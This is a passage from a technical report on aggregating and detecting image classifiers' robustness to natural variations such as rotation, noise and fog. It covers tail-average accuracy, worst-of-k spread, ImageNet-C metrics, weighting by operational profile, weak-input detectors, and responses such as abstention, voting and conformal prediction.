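Rice and colleagues therefore shift the sampling gradually towards the bad neighbours. They raise a number t from 0 to q in small increments, and at each value draw neighbours with probability proportional to their usual probability times ℓ(x′)^t. In the example, bad neighbours make up 1% of the draws at t = 0, about half at t = 1 and 99% at t = 2. The geometric mean of the losses from all the draws estimates the measure. The method produces the draws by taking small steps from one neighbour to the next, usually guided by the gradient, so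 it could miss an isolated band of bad angles, as multi-level splitting could.

Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear meaning for someone choosing a classifier, whereas a tolerance of ρ = 0.01 means that up to one neighbour in 100 may fail. They compared several training methods on CIFAR-10, using random pixel noise of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Their own method trains the network on the tail average within each neighbourhood.

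| Training | Originals | Mean under noise | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Tail average | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The standard network beats the PGD-trained one by 7 points on the mean and still leads at a tolerance of 5%, but falls 3 points behind at 1%. This is because the PGD-trained network gets more images wrong but noise rarely changes its answers, so it resembles B, while the standard network has more images for which it misclassifies a few noisy copies. Training on the tail average gave the best result at every tolerance, though the resulting network had almost no resistance to attack.

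The ranking can also reverse depending on which images the tester counts. In a similar comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that ProbAcc(0.01) was 89.8% for standard training and 98.0% for PGD training, but they counted only images that each network labelled correctly before noise was added. Out of all test images, the figures are about 85% and 82%, which puts standard training ahead. Robey and colleagues counted every image and found PGD training ahead, so at this tolerance the ranking seems to depend on how each group trained its networks.

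A strict tolerance also needs a large sample. If a tester samples 100 neighbours and allows one failure, an image with a true failure rate of 1.5% would pass a 1% tolerance 56% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that one image's failure rate is within 1%, the tester needs 299 neighbours, all classified correctly.

### Finding hidden spread in published figures

Few papers publish a score for every input, but two aggregates from the same test can reveal a good deal about the spread. If every input had the same neighbour accuracy M, worst-of-ten accuracy would be M¹⁰. If every input scored either 0 or 1, it would be M. Any other mixture lies between these limits. Engstrom and colleagues published both figures for their standard networks under rotations and shifts:

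| Images | Mean neighbour accuracy | Worst of ten, if all scores were equal | Worst of ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2% | 55.2% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 1.0% | 47.8% |

The measured figures are far above what equal scores would give, so the errors must be concentrated in some images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have similar means, but ImageNet is much closer to the all-or-nothing limit. This is probably partly because the ImageNet network mislabelled 24% of the original photographs, compared with 7% for the CIFAR-10 network. Many ImageNet photographs may have had low scores because the network didn't recognise them at any angle.

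These figures also set a minimum for the share of weak inputs. If a is one image's neighbour accuracy, the expression 1.36a − 0.36a¹⁰ is at least 1, apart from rounding, for any a from 0.75 to 1, and it is never negative for lower scores. Its average over all the images is therefore at least the share of images that score 0.75 or more. That average depends only on the two published figures. For CIFAR-10 it is 1.36 × 0.609 − 0.36 × 0.201, or 0.76, so at least 24% of the images were weak, scoring below 0.75. For ImageNet it is 0.69, so at least 31% were weak. The true shares could be much higher, but Engstrom and colleagues didn't publish scores for individual images.

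Even two neighbours per input are enough to measure spread. The variance of the true scores is

Var(a) = W₂ − M²

where W₂ is worst-of-two accuracy. For A, this is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. For B, it is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is a standard deviation of 0.4. A benchmark that reported worst-of-two accuracy beside the mean would let readers tell A from B at very little cost.

A tester can apply the same reasoning to a language model by asking it each question several times. Suppose it answers correctly 97% of the time but gets all five tries right on only 86% of the questions. Errors spread evenly over the questions would produce this result, because 0.97⁵ is about 0.86. If it got all 20 tries right on 86% of the questions, the errors would have to be concentrated in some questions, because an even spread would give only 54%.

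According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a common pitfall in testing language models is the related mistake of treating one accuracy score as representative of robustness across different wordings of a prompt. Close variants of a question play much the same role as neighbours of a photograph, so the same aggregates apply.

### How much of the loss comes from weak inputs

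Weak inputs account for more than half of the errors that Zhong and colleagues measured on the neighbours of CIFAR-10 test images. Their table lists a "robust accuracy" for each network. This term often means accuracy under attack, but a note to the table defines it as the average neighbour accuracy of the test images. It was 68.5%, 74.8% and 75.5% for the three CIFAR-10 networks, an average of 72.9%, which is 27.1 points below a perfect score.

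On average, weak inputs made up 42% of the images but caused at least 15.5 of the 27.1 points lost, or 57%. The 20% of images that scored below 0.50 each lost more than half of their neighbours, which adds up to at least 10 points. The 22% that scored between 0.50 and 0.75 each lost more than a quarter, which adds at least 5.5 points. Weak inputs could have caused nearly all of the loss if most of the other images had scored close to 1.

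The same calculation for each network, using the approximate shares of weak inputs given earlier, gives a minimum for how much of the loss comes from weak inputs. This minimum is 54% to 60% on CIFAR-10, 62% to 64% on Fashion-MNIST, and 47% to 53% on SVHN, which had the fewest weak inputs.

Some of this loss comes from images that the networks mislabel even without rotation or shift. The three CIFAR-10 networks mislabelled 10.4% of the original images on average, and most of those images probably score badly at any angle. Subtracting mean neighbour accuracy from test accuracy gives a drop of 16.7 points due to the variation itself. A developer deciding what to fix would want to separate weak inputs that the network fails to recognise in their original form from those it mislabels only after they are rotated or shifted.

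### Averaging over kinds of change

A benchmark that covers many kinds of change has to average over them as well as over inputs. Croce and colleagues use a plain average of accuracy over corruption types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich, whose ImageNet-C benchmark has 15 main types at five severities each, compare each type with a baseline first. The corruption error for type c is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E₀(s, c)

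where E(s, c) is the network's error rate at severity s and E₀(s, c) is the error rate of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages CE(c) over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by the baseline's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the result, but it can change the ranking. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 50% of noisy images and 10% of foggy ones, while a new network misclassifies 40% and 15%. The new network has a lower plain average error, at 27.5% compared with 30%. But its corruption errors are 80% and 150%, so its mean corruption error (mCE) is 115%, which makes it look worse than the baseline. The rankings differ because the plain average weights every error equally, while the mCE weights every proportional change equally. Neither accounts for how often fog occurs.

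A network can also lower its mCE just by recognising more clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version, which subtracts the error rate on clean images before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E(clean)) / Σₛ (E₀(s, c) − E₀(clean))

On this measure, the much more accurate networks that followed AlexNet improved little on it. They made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors in general.

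Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests stability with short sequences in which an image changes a little from one frame to the next, for example by rotating slightly. For n sequences of r frames, the flip probability is

(1/(n(r − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

where xᵢⱼ is frame j of sequence i, and j runs from 2 to r. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, they compare each frame with the clean original instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate.

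The flip rate measures how often a classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next, which neighbour accuracy misses. Like other measures of consistency, it doesn't use the correct label. Suppose a classifier labels 16 of 31 frames correctly. If it is right for the first 16 and then settles on one wrong label, its answer changes once in 30 steps. If it alternates between the right label and a wrong one, its answer changes at every step. Neighbour accuracy is 52% in both cases, but when a camera watches a scene continuously, a flickering answer causes different problems from a steady one.

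Averaging over corruption types can hide a serious weakness to one of them. Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions but sharply lowered accuracy under reduced contrast. Croce and colleagues publish a breakdown by type and severity alongside their average, so readers can see such a drop.

Even that breakdown can't show whether the same images fail each time. If accuracy is 80% for each of 15 corruptions, every image might fail under three of them, or one fifth of the images might fail under all 15. To find out, a reader needs the result for each image under each corruption. For 10,000 images and 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, that is 750,000 right-or-wrong entries, which would fit in less than 100 kilobytes.

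### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

The mean neighbour accuracy gives every test input the same weight, but some kinds of input may be much more common in use than in the test set. A weighted mean allows for this:

M(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and reflect how often inputs like xᵢ occur. Reliability engineers call this pattern of use an operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. They estimate how often the classifier fails in each cell and how likely an input in use is to fall there, then multiply the two and add up the results. The total estimates the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input it receives.

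Classifier A scores 80% on every photograph, so its mean is 80% however the photographs are weighted. B's weighted mean can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because it scores 0% on 200 photographs and 100% on the rest. If photographs like those 200 make up 2% of what the camera records, B's weighted mean is 98%, and if they make up half, it is 50%. The more the local scores vary, the more the aggregate depends on the choice of inputs. A developer who knows only that the mean is 80% can't tell whether moving the camera to another town will change it.

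Any comparison of classifiers' robustness on a fixed test set depends on which inputs the set contains. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) measures local robustness as the radius around an input within which the label stays the same. It points out that the mean radius falls if the test set contains many inputs near the boundary between classes, and rises if it contains many far from it. The smallest radius is even less stable, since removing one input can change it. A test set that leans towards easy or hard inputs therefore gives only weak evidence about which of two classifiers is more robust.

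Weighting makes the mean less precise. If some inputs carry much more weight than others, the mean is only about as precise as one taken over 1/Σᵢ wᵢ² equally weighted inputs. Suppose a test set has 900 photographs taken by day and 100 taken at night, but 90% of the pictures in use are taken at night. If the 1,000 photographs are weighted to match, their mean is only about as precise as one from 123 equally weighted photographs. The tester would do better to collect more night photographs than to rely on the weights.

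The weights are also estimates. A new product may have no record of use, and the profile can change with the season or the customer. If a tester reports the score for each condition separately, anyone with a better profile can recalculate the total. Weights based only on how often an input occurs also ignore how much damage an error would do. A car may rarely encounter a pedestrian in heavy snow, but a tester would still want to give that case meaningful weight.

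### More inputs or more neighbours

With a limited number of test runs, a tester has to choose between testing more inputs and testing more neighbours of each. For n randomly chosen inputs with m independent neighbours each, the variance of the estimated mean is

(V + U/m) / n

Here V is the variance of the true scores and U is the average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ). More neighbours reduce only the U term, while more inputs reduce both. With 10,000 runs in total, the standard errors for the two classifiers would be:

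| Inputs | Neighbours of each | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

The split doesn't matter for A, because all its inputs have the same score. For B, the other 49 neighbours of a photograph add no information, because they always give the same result as the first. Real classifiers lie between the two, so for a given number of runs, the mean is most precise when we test as many inputs as possible with one neighbour each.

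That advice assumes that adding an input takes no more effort than adding a neighbour, but it often takes more because someone has to find and label the input. If a new labelled input takes as much effort as c runs of the classifier, the best number of neighbours per input is about √(cU/V). In the earlier example of 1,000 images with true scores from 0.40 to 0.98, V was 0.0415 and U was 0.109, so if a new input takes as much effort as 100 runs, the best number is about 16. If the tester cares only about a fixed set of inputs, such as every product in a catalogue, and has tested them all, only testing more neighbours can reduce the error.

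The mean is also the only one of these aggregates that works with a single neighbour per input. On such a test, A and B would each get about 80% of the pictures right, so the results would not distinguish them. Worst-of-ten accuracy requires at least ten neighbours per input, and the share of weak inputs requires around 50 or more if many scores lie near the threshold. A tester can estimate the mean and the spread from two neighbours of every available input, and then estimate the share of weak inputs from several hundred neighbours for a random subset.

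## Finding weak inputs while a classifier is in use

Neighbour accuracy can't be measured while a classifier is in use, because the images it receives are unlabelled. A system can run the classifier on rotated or shifted copies of a new image, but it can't count how many of the answers are right. Zhong and colleagues built two detectors that use other signs to identify weak inputs, meaning those whose neighbour accuracy is below a chosen threshold. DeepRobust-W (white-box) uses the classifier's internal features, while DeepRobust-B (black-box) uses only its answers.

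### The two detectors

DeepRobust-W is a second neural network. It predicts weakness from an image's feature vector, the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer. A developer builds it in four steps:

1. Draw 50 neighbours of each training image and run the classifier on all of them.
2. Use the known labels to calculate each image's neighbour accuracy, and mark the image as weak or strong.
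3. Record the feature vector of each original image.
4. Train the second network to predict the mark from the feature vector.

This can work because weak inputs tend to lie near the edges of their class's region in feature space. The classifier computes the feature vector of a new image anyway, so the detector adds little computation. However, the developer needs the training data and access to the classifier's inner layers.

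DeepRobust-B needs neither, but it has to run the classifier more often:

1. Draw 15 random neighbours of the new image and run the classifier on them.
2. Calculate the share pᵢ of the predictions that fall in each class i.
3. Add up the squares of these shares to get the Simpson index, λ = Σᵢ pᵢ².
4. Flag the image as weak if λ is not above a threshold chosen in advance.

The index is 1 when all the predictions agree and falls as they spread over more classes. If two of five predictions are "cat" and three are "dog", the index is (2/5)² + (3/5)² = 0.52. If two are "cat", two are "dog" and one is "bird", it is (2/5)² + (2/5)² + (1/5)² = 0.36. For the two birds at the start of the report, the index was 0.36 for the weak one and 1 for the strong one. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the 15 extra predictions took about half a millisecond.

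Zhong and colleagues score both detectors by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are weak, and recall is the share of weak inputs that the detector flags. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a dataset contains 160 weak images, and a detector flags 100 images, 80 of them weak. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 62%. The table gives the average F1 over nine combinations of network and dataset. The last row is an estimate for a rule that flags every input, based on the approximate shares of weak inputs given earlier.

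| Method | Weak means below 0.75 | Weak means below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust-W | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| DeepRobust-B | 96.5% | 72.9% |
| Low confidence | 26% | 15% |
| Flag every input | 62% | 32% |

F1 depends heavily on how common weak inputs are. The crude rule flags every input, so its recall is perfect and its precision equals the share of weak inputs. This makes its F1 fairly high when many inputs are weak. DeepRobust-W beats the crude rule by 15 points at the 0.75 threshold and by 29 at the 0.50 threshold, so DeepRobust-W's lower F1 at 0.50 doesn't mean it is less useful there.

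A developer can also trade precision for recall by training DeepRobust-W on more weak examples. For one CIFAR-10 network at the 0.50 threshold, this raised recall from 52% to 70% and lowered precision from 66% to 54%.

### Why confidence misses most weak inputs

A simpler warning sign is low confidence, where confidence is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. On CIFAR-10, with the ResN network and the 0.75 threshold, Zhong and colleagues flagged 1,424 images this way, and 1,218 of them (86%) were weak. But the test set contained about 5,100 weak images, so this method missed about three quarters of them. On Fashion-MNIST with VGG, 392 of the 397 flagged images were weak, although there were more than 7,000 weak images in total.

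Precision is high because an original image that the classifier is unsure about is usually near a boundary between classes, where a slight rotation can easily change the label. Recall is low because the classifier labels many weak images correctly with high confidence. A network trained only on upright clothing may be confident about an upright coat and still fail when the coat is tilted.

Flagging images below a somewhat higher confidence cutoff would catch more weak inputs but also cause more false alarms. Zhong and colleagues give counts for only one cutoff, so the table probably understates how useful confidence could be.

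Han and colleagues also compared how well small networks could distinguish images by robustness and by confidence. Their network for telling CIFAR-10 images with high robustness to noise from those with low robustness was right 92% of the time. The same kind of network, trained to tell images that received high confidence from those that received low confidence, was right only 58% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 74% and 55%.

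This suggests that robustness to noise depends on visible features, such as contrast, more than confidence does. Neither network had to predict robustness from confidence, so the 58% doesn't measure how well confidence predicts robustness. The test was also small and easy, because Han and colleagues used only the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring images in each class and held back a tenth of them for testing. For CIFAR-10 that left 50 test images, so 58% is 29 correct answers, which is compatible with guessing.

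Their image-by-image comparison of the two scores gives more direct evidence. For an ordinary network, confidence and robustness to noise were not strongly correlated. The correlation was higher, but still mild, for networks trained to be more robust.

### When the neighbours agree on a wrong label

Agreement is a good substitute for accuracy only if the most common label is the correct one. With two classes, inputs with neighbour accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2 both have an index of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the classifier gives every neighbour the same wrong label, the index is 1, so the input looks perfectly strong.

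Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, produced errors of this kind on purpose. They removed 98% of the birds and cats from a CIFAR-10 training set. The resulting network recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but it gave 82% of slightly altered copies of these images the same label as the originals. They also found stable errors in networks that classify retinal scans. One recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, a type of deposit rare in its training data, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

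The ambiguity of the index matters much more at the 0.50 threshold than at 0.75. With 16 predictions, one for the original input and 15 for its neighbours, an input is strong at the 0.75 threshold if at least 12 are correct, and its index is then at least 0.578. If 11 or fewer are correct, the index is at most 0.570, unless 12 or more predictions agree on one wrong label. Apart from that exception, a cutoff between 0.570 and 0.578 separates weak from strong inputs. At the 0.50 threshold, the index ranges for weak and strong inputs overlap. With nine correct predictions, the index can be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.51, and with seven it can be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.51.

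This helps explain why DeepRobust-B's average F1 falls by 24 points between the two thresholds, but it can't be the only cause. DeepRobust-W doesn't use agreement, and its F1 falls too, by 16 points, probably in part because fewer inputs are weak at 0.50. AUC, which here is the chance that a random weak input has a lower index than a random strong one, isn't affected by how common weak inputs are. Zhong and colleagues report AUCs above 0.97 for every network at the 0.75 threshold, but only above 0.87 at 0.50, so agreement seems to rank inputs less well at the lower threshold.

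The F1 of 96.5% also seems too high for a detector that uses only 15 neighbours. For VGG on Fashion-MNIST, about 43% of the images had a neighbour accuracy between 0.50 and 0.75. If these accuracies were spread evenly over that range, a fresh sample of 15 neighbours would make about 7% of all the images look strong by chance, even if the labels were known. DeepRobust-B missed only about 0.7%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the index and the neighbour accuracy from the same 15 neighbours. If so, the 96.5% measures how well agreement replaces the missing labels, but not how well 15 neighbours predict the result of a larger sample.

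Zhong and colleagues describe setting the cutoff at the highest index found among known weak inputs. But a single weak input with a stable wrong label would push the cutoff close to 1, and the detector would then flag almost any input with one stray prediction. A developer could instead choose a cutoff that gives an acceptable balance of precision and recall on labelled images.

### Steering angles in rain and fog

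Zhong and colleagues also tested DeepRobust-W on three networks that steer a car from camera images, using added rain and fog as the natural variation. The images were recorded on three tracks in a driving simulator for *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Zhong and colleagues based the largest acceptable error in steering angle on each network's mean squared error on unaltered images.

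The average F1 was 58.2% at the 0.75 threshold and 47.9% at the 0.50 threshold. At 0.75, the detector scored 78.9% for the Epoch network, 54.1% for DAVE-2 and 41.7% for Chauffeur. The counts behind these scores imply that about 59% of Epoch's inputs were weak, so flagging every input would have scored about 74%, only slightly below the detector's score for Epoch, its highest. For Chauffeur, where about 17% of inputs were weak, the detector found roughly a third of them, and half of its warnings were false alarms.

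DeepRobust-B can't work on steering angles because the index counts identical predictions. Two predicted angles are almost never exactly equal, so each of 16 predictions would form its own class. The index would then be 16 × (1/16)² = 0.0625 for every image, whether the angles differed by a hundredth of a degree or by 40 degrees. Zhong and colleagues add that a moving car has no time to try many variations of each image.

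A measure of spread, such as the standard deviation of the predicted angles, would avoid the first problem. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) tested numerical measures of uncertainty by checking whether they were higher when the predicted angle would take the car off the road, and whether they rose before a crash. Judging success by crashes also avoids having to decide how large an error in the angle is too large, which *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes as difficult to decide in advance. That paper predicts collisions and departures from the road instead.

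### Later detectors

Most recent work tries to detect wrong answers instead of weak inputs. The two overlap, but a weak input often has a correct label.

Kalita and Singh asked whether agreement helps detect wrong answers once the classifier's confidence is known. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a 2-degree rotation and slight blur, and scored the image on how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence moved. On ordinary images, this score detected wrong answers less well than confidence alone for every family of models. For one group of 16 networks, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.819 for this score, 0.876 for confidence and 0.700 for label agreement alone.

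They explain this with an inequality. Before a classifier calculates probabilities, it gives each class a raw score. Let γ be the top class's lead over the runner-up, and let Δ be the list of changes in the raw scores when the image changes. The label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂

Confidence already reflects the lead γ, so agreement can add information only if Δ tends to be larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Among images with similar leads, Δ hardly tended to be larger for wrong answers (AUC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

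Agreement did help when noise had made the classifier overconfident. On four kinds of noise, the consistency score's AUC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the lead γ's. But Kalita and Singh needed labelled examples of similar noise to combine the score usefully with confidence. When they fitted the combination on clean images alone, most of the benefit disappeared.

Developers can also use the inequality to identify stable inputs without generating neighbours while the classifier is in use. They apply the six changes to a set of unlabelled images in advance, record the largest √2 ‖Δ‖₂ for each image, and find the level that about 95% of the images stay below. The system then certifies any new image whose lead γ exceeds that level. If new images come from the same source, the chance that an image is certified and still changes label under any of the six changes is at most 5%. In tests, this happened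 for 0.02% of images. The method certified 23% of images on average, but only about 1% for one group of networks on CIFAR-10. Certified labels can still be wrong, although 98.9% were correct.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) introduces CANARY, a detector for confident errors that, like DeepRobust-W, uses the second-to-last layer. It removes the main directions of variation from the feature vector, because these mostly repeat information already in the confidence score. It then measures how far the remainder is from the remainders for correctly labelled training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with confidence. In 382 of 385 tests on altered or unfamiliar images, CANARY ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone. The gains were smallest where confidence already worked well.

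A system can also compare similar inputs that it receives in normal use. Gupta, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, propose a monitor that watches a classifier's inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when two similar inputs get dissimilar outputs. For a camera, successive frames could provide similar inputs without extra runs of the classifier, but the alarm comes only after the second frame.

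### Responding to a warning

The simplest response to a weak input is to withhold the answer. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) describes a failure detector for networks that estimate depth from images. Keeping only the 70% of inputs that the detector rated most reliable cut the failure rate from 35.0% to 18.7%, so about 73% of the rejected inputs were failures. The detector doesn't supply a better depth estimate, so the rejected inputs have to be handled another way.

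A hospital can pass a rejected image to a doctor, but this takes a lot of doctors' time if the detector flags many inputs. With the ResN network on CIFAR-10 and the 0.75 threshold, a perfect detector of weak inputs would send about half of all images to a person, and the network would have labelled more than three of these correctly for every one it got wrong. A lower threshold would send fewer images. A moving car can't wait for a person to check an image. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) mentions systems that discard an unsafe output and let traditional software take over.

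Taking another image helps if it changes the condition that caused the error. A steadier camera may remove a tilt, but a photograph taken a moment later in the same fog will probably cause the same error.

The system can also take a vote over the neighbours, but this helps only when the correct label is the most common one. Suppose there are two possible labels and the classifier is right on 60% of an input's neighbours. A majority vote over 15 of them is right 79% of the time. If the classifier is right on only 40%, the vote is right 21% of the time. Agreement can't distinguish these two inputs, since both have about the same expected index.

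Voting can sharply reduce accuracy if the network never trained on the variation. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, averaged predictions over 50 altered copies of each small medical image, and accuracy fell in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset. The worst fall was from 87.0% to 55.4%, on images of bowel tissue. Medeiros attributes much of the loss to training only on unaltered images. In contrast, Engstrom and colleagues found that voting helped networks trained on rotations and shifts. Medeiros recommends checking the effect on separate labelled images first, and including the original image in the vote.

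Restricting the vote to uncertain inputs saves computation. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) tested this on tissue images, averaging over rotated and flipped copies only when the original prediction was uncertain. Averaging for just those images, 21% of the total, kept about 85% of the benefit of averaging for every image, though the gain was only 0.43 percentage points. When averaging changed a label, the original prediction was almost no help in telling whether the change was a correction or a new error. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) uses low agreement between altered copies to decide when a vision-language model should adjust itself to an input before answering.

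If a person will make the final decision, the system can return several possible labels instead of one. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose how many labels to include, so that the set contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) combined conformal prediction with predictions on altered copies of each input. On images from a different source than the training data, the sets became 14% smaller on average and contained the correct label just as often.
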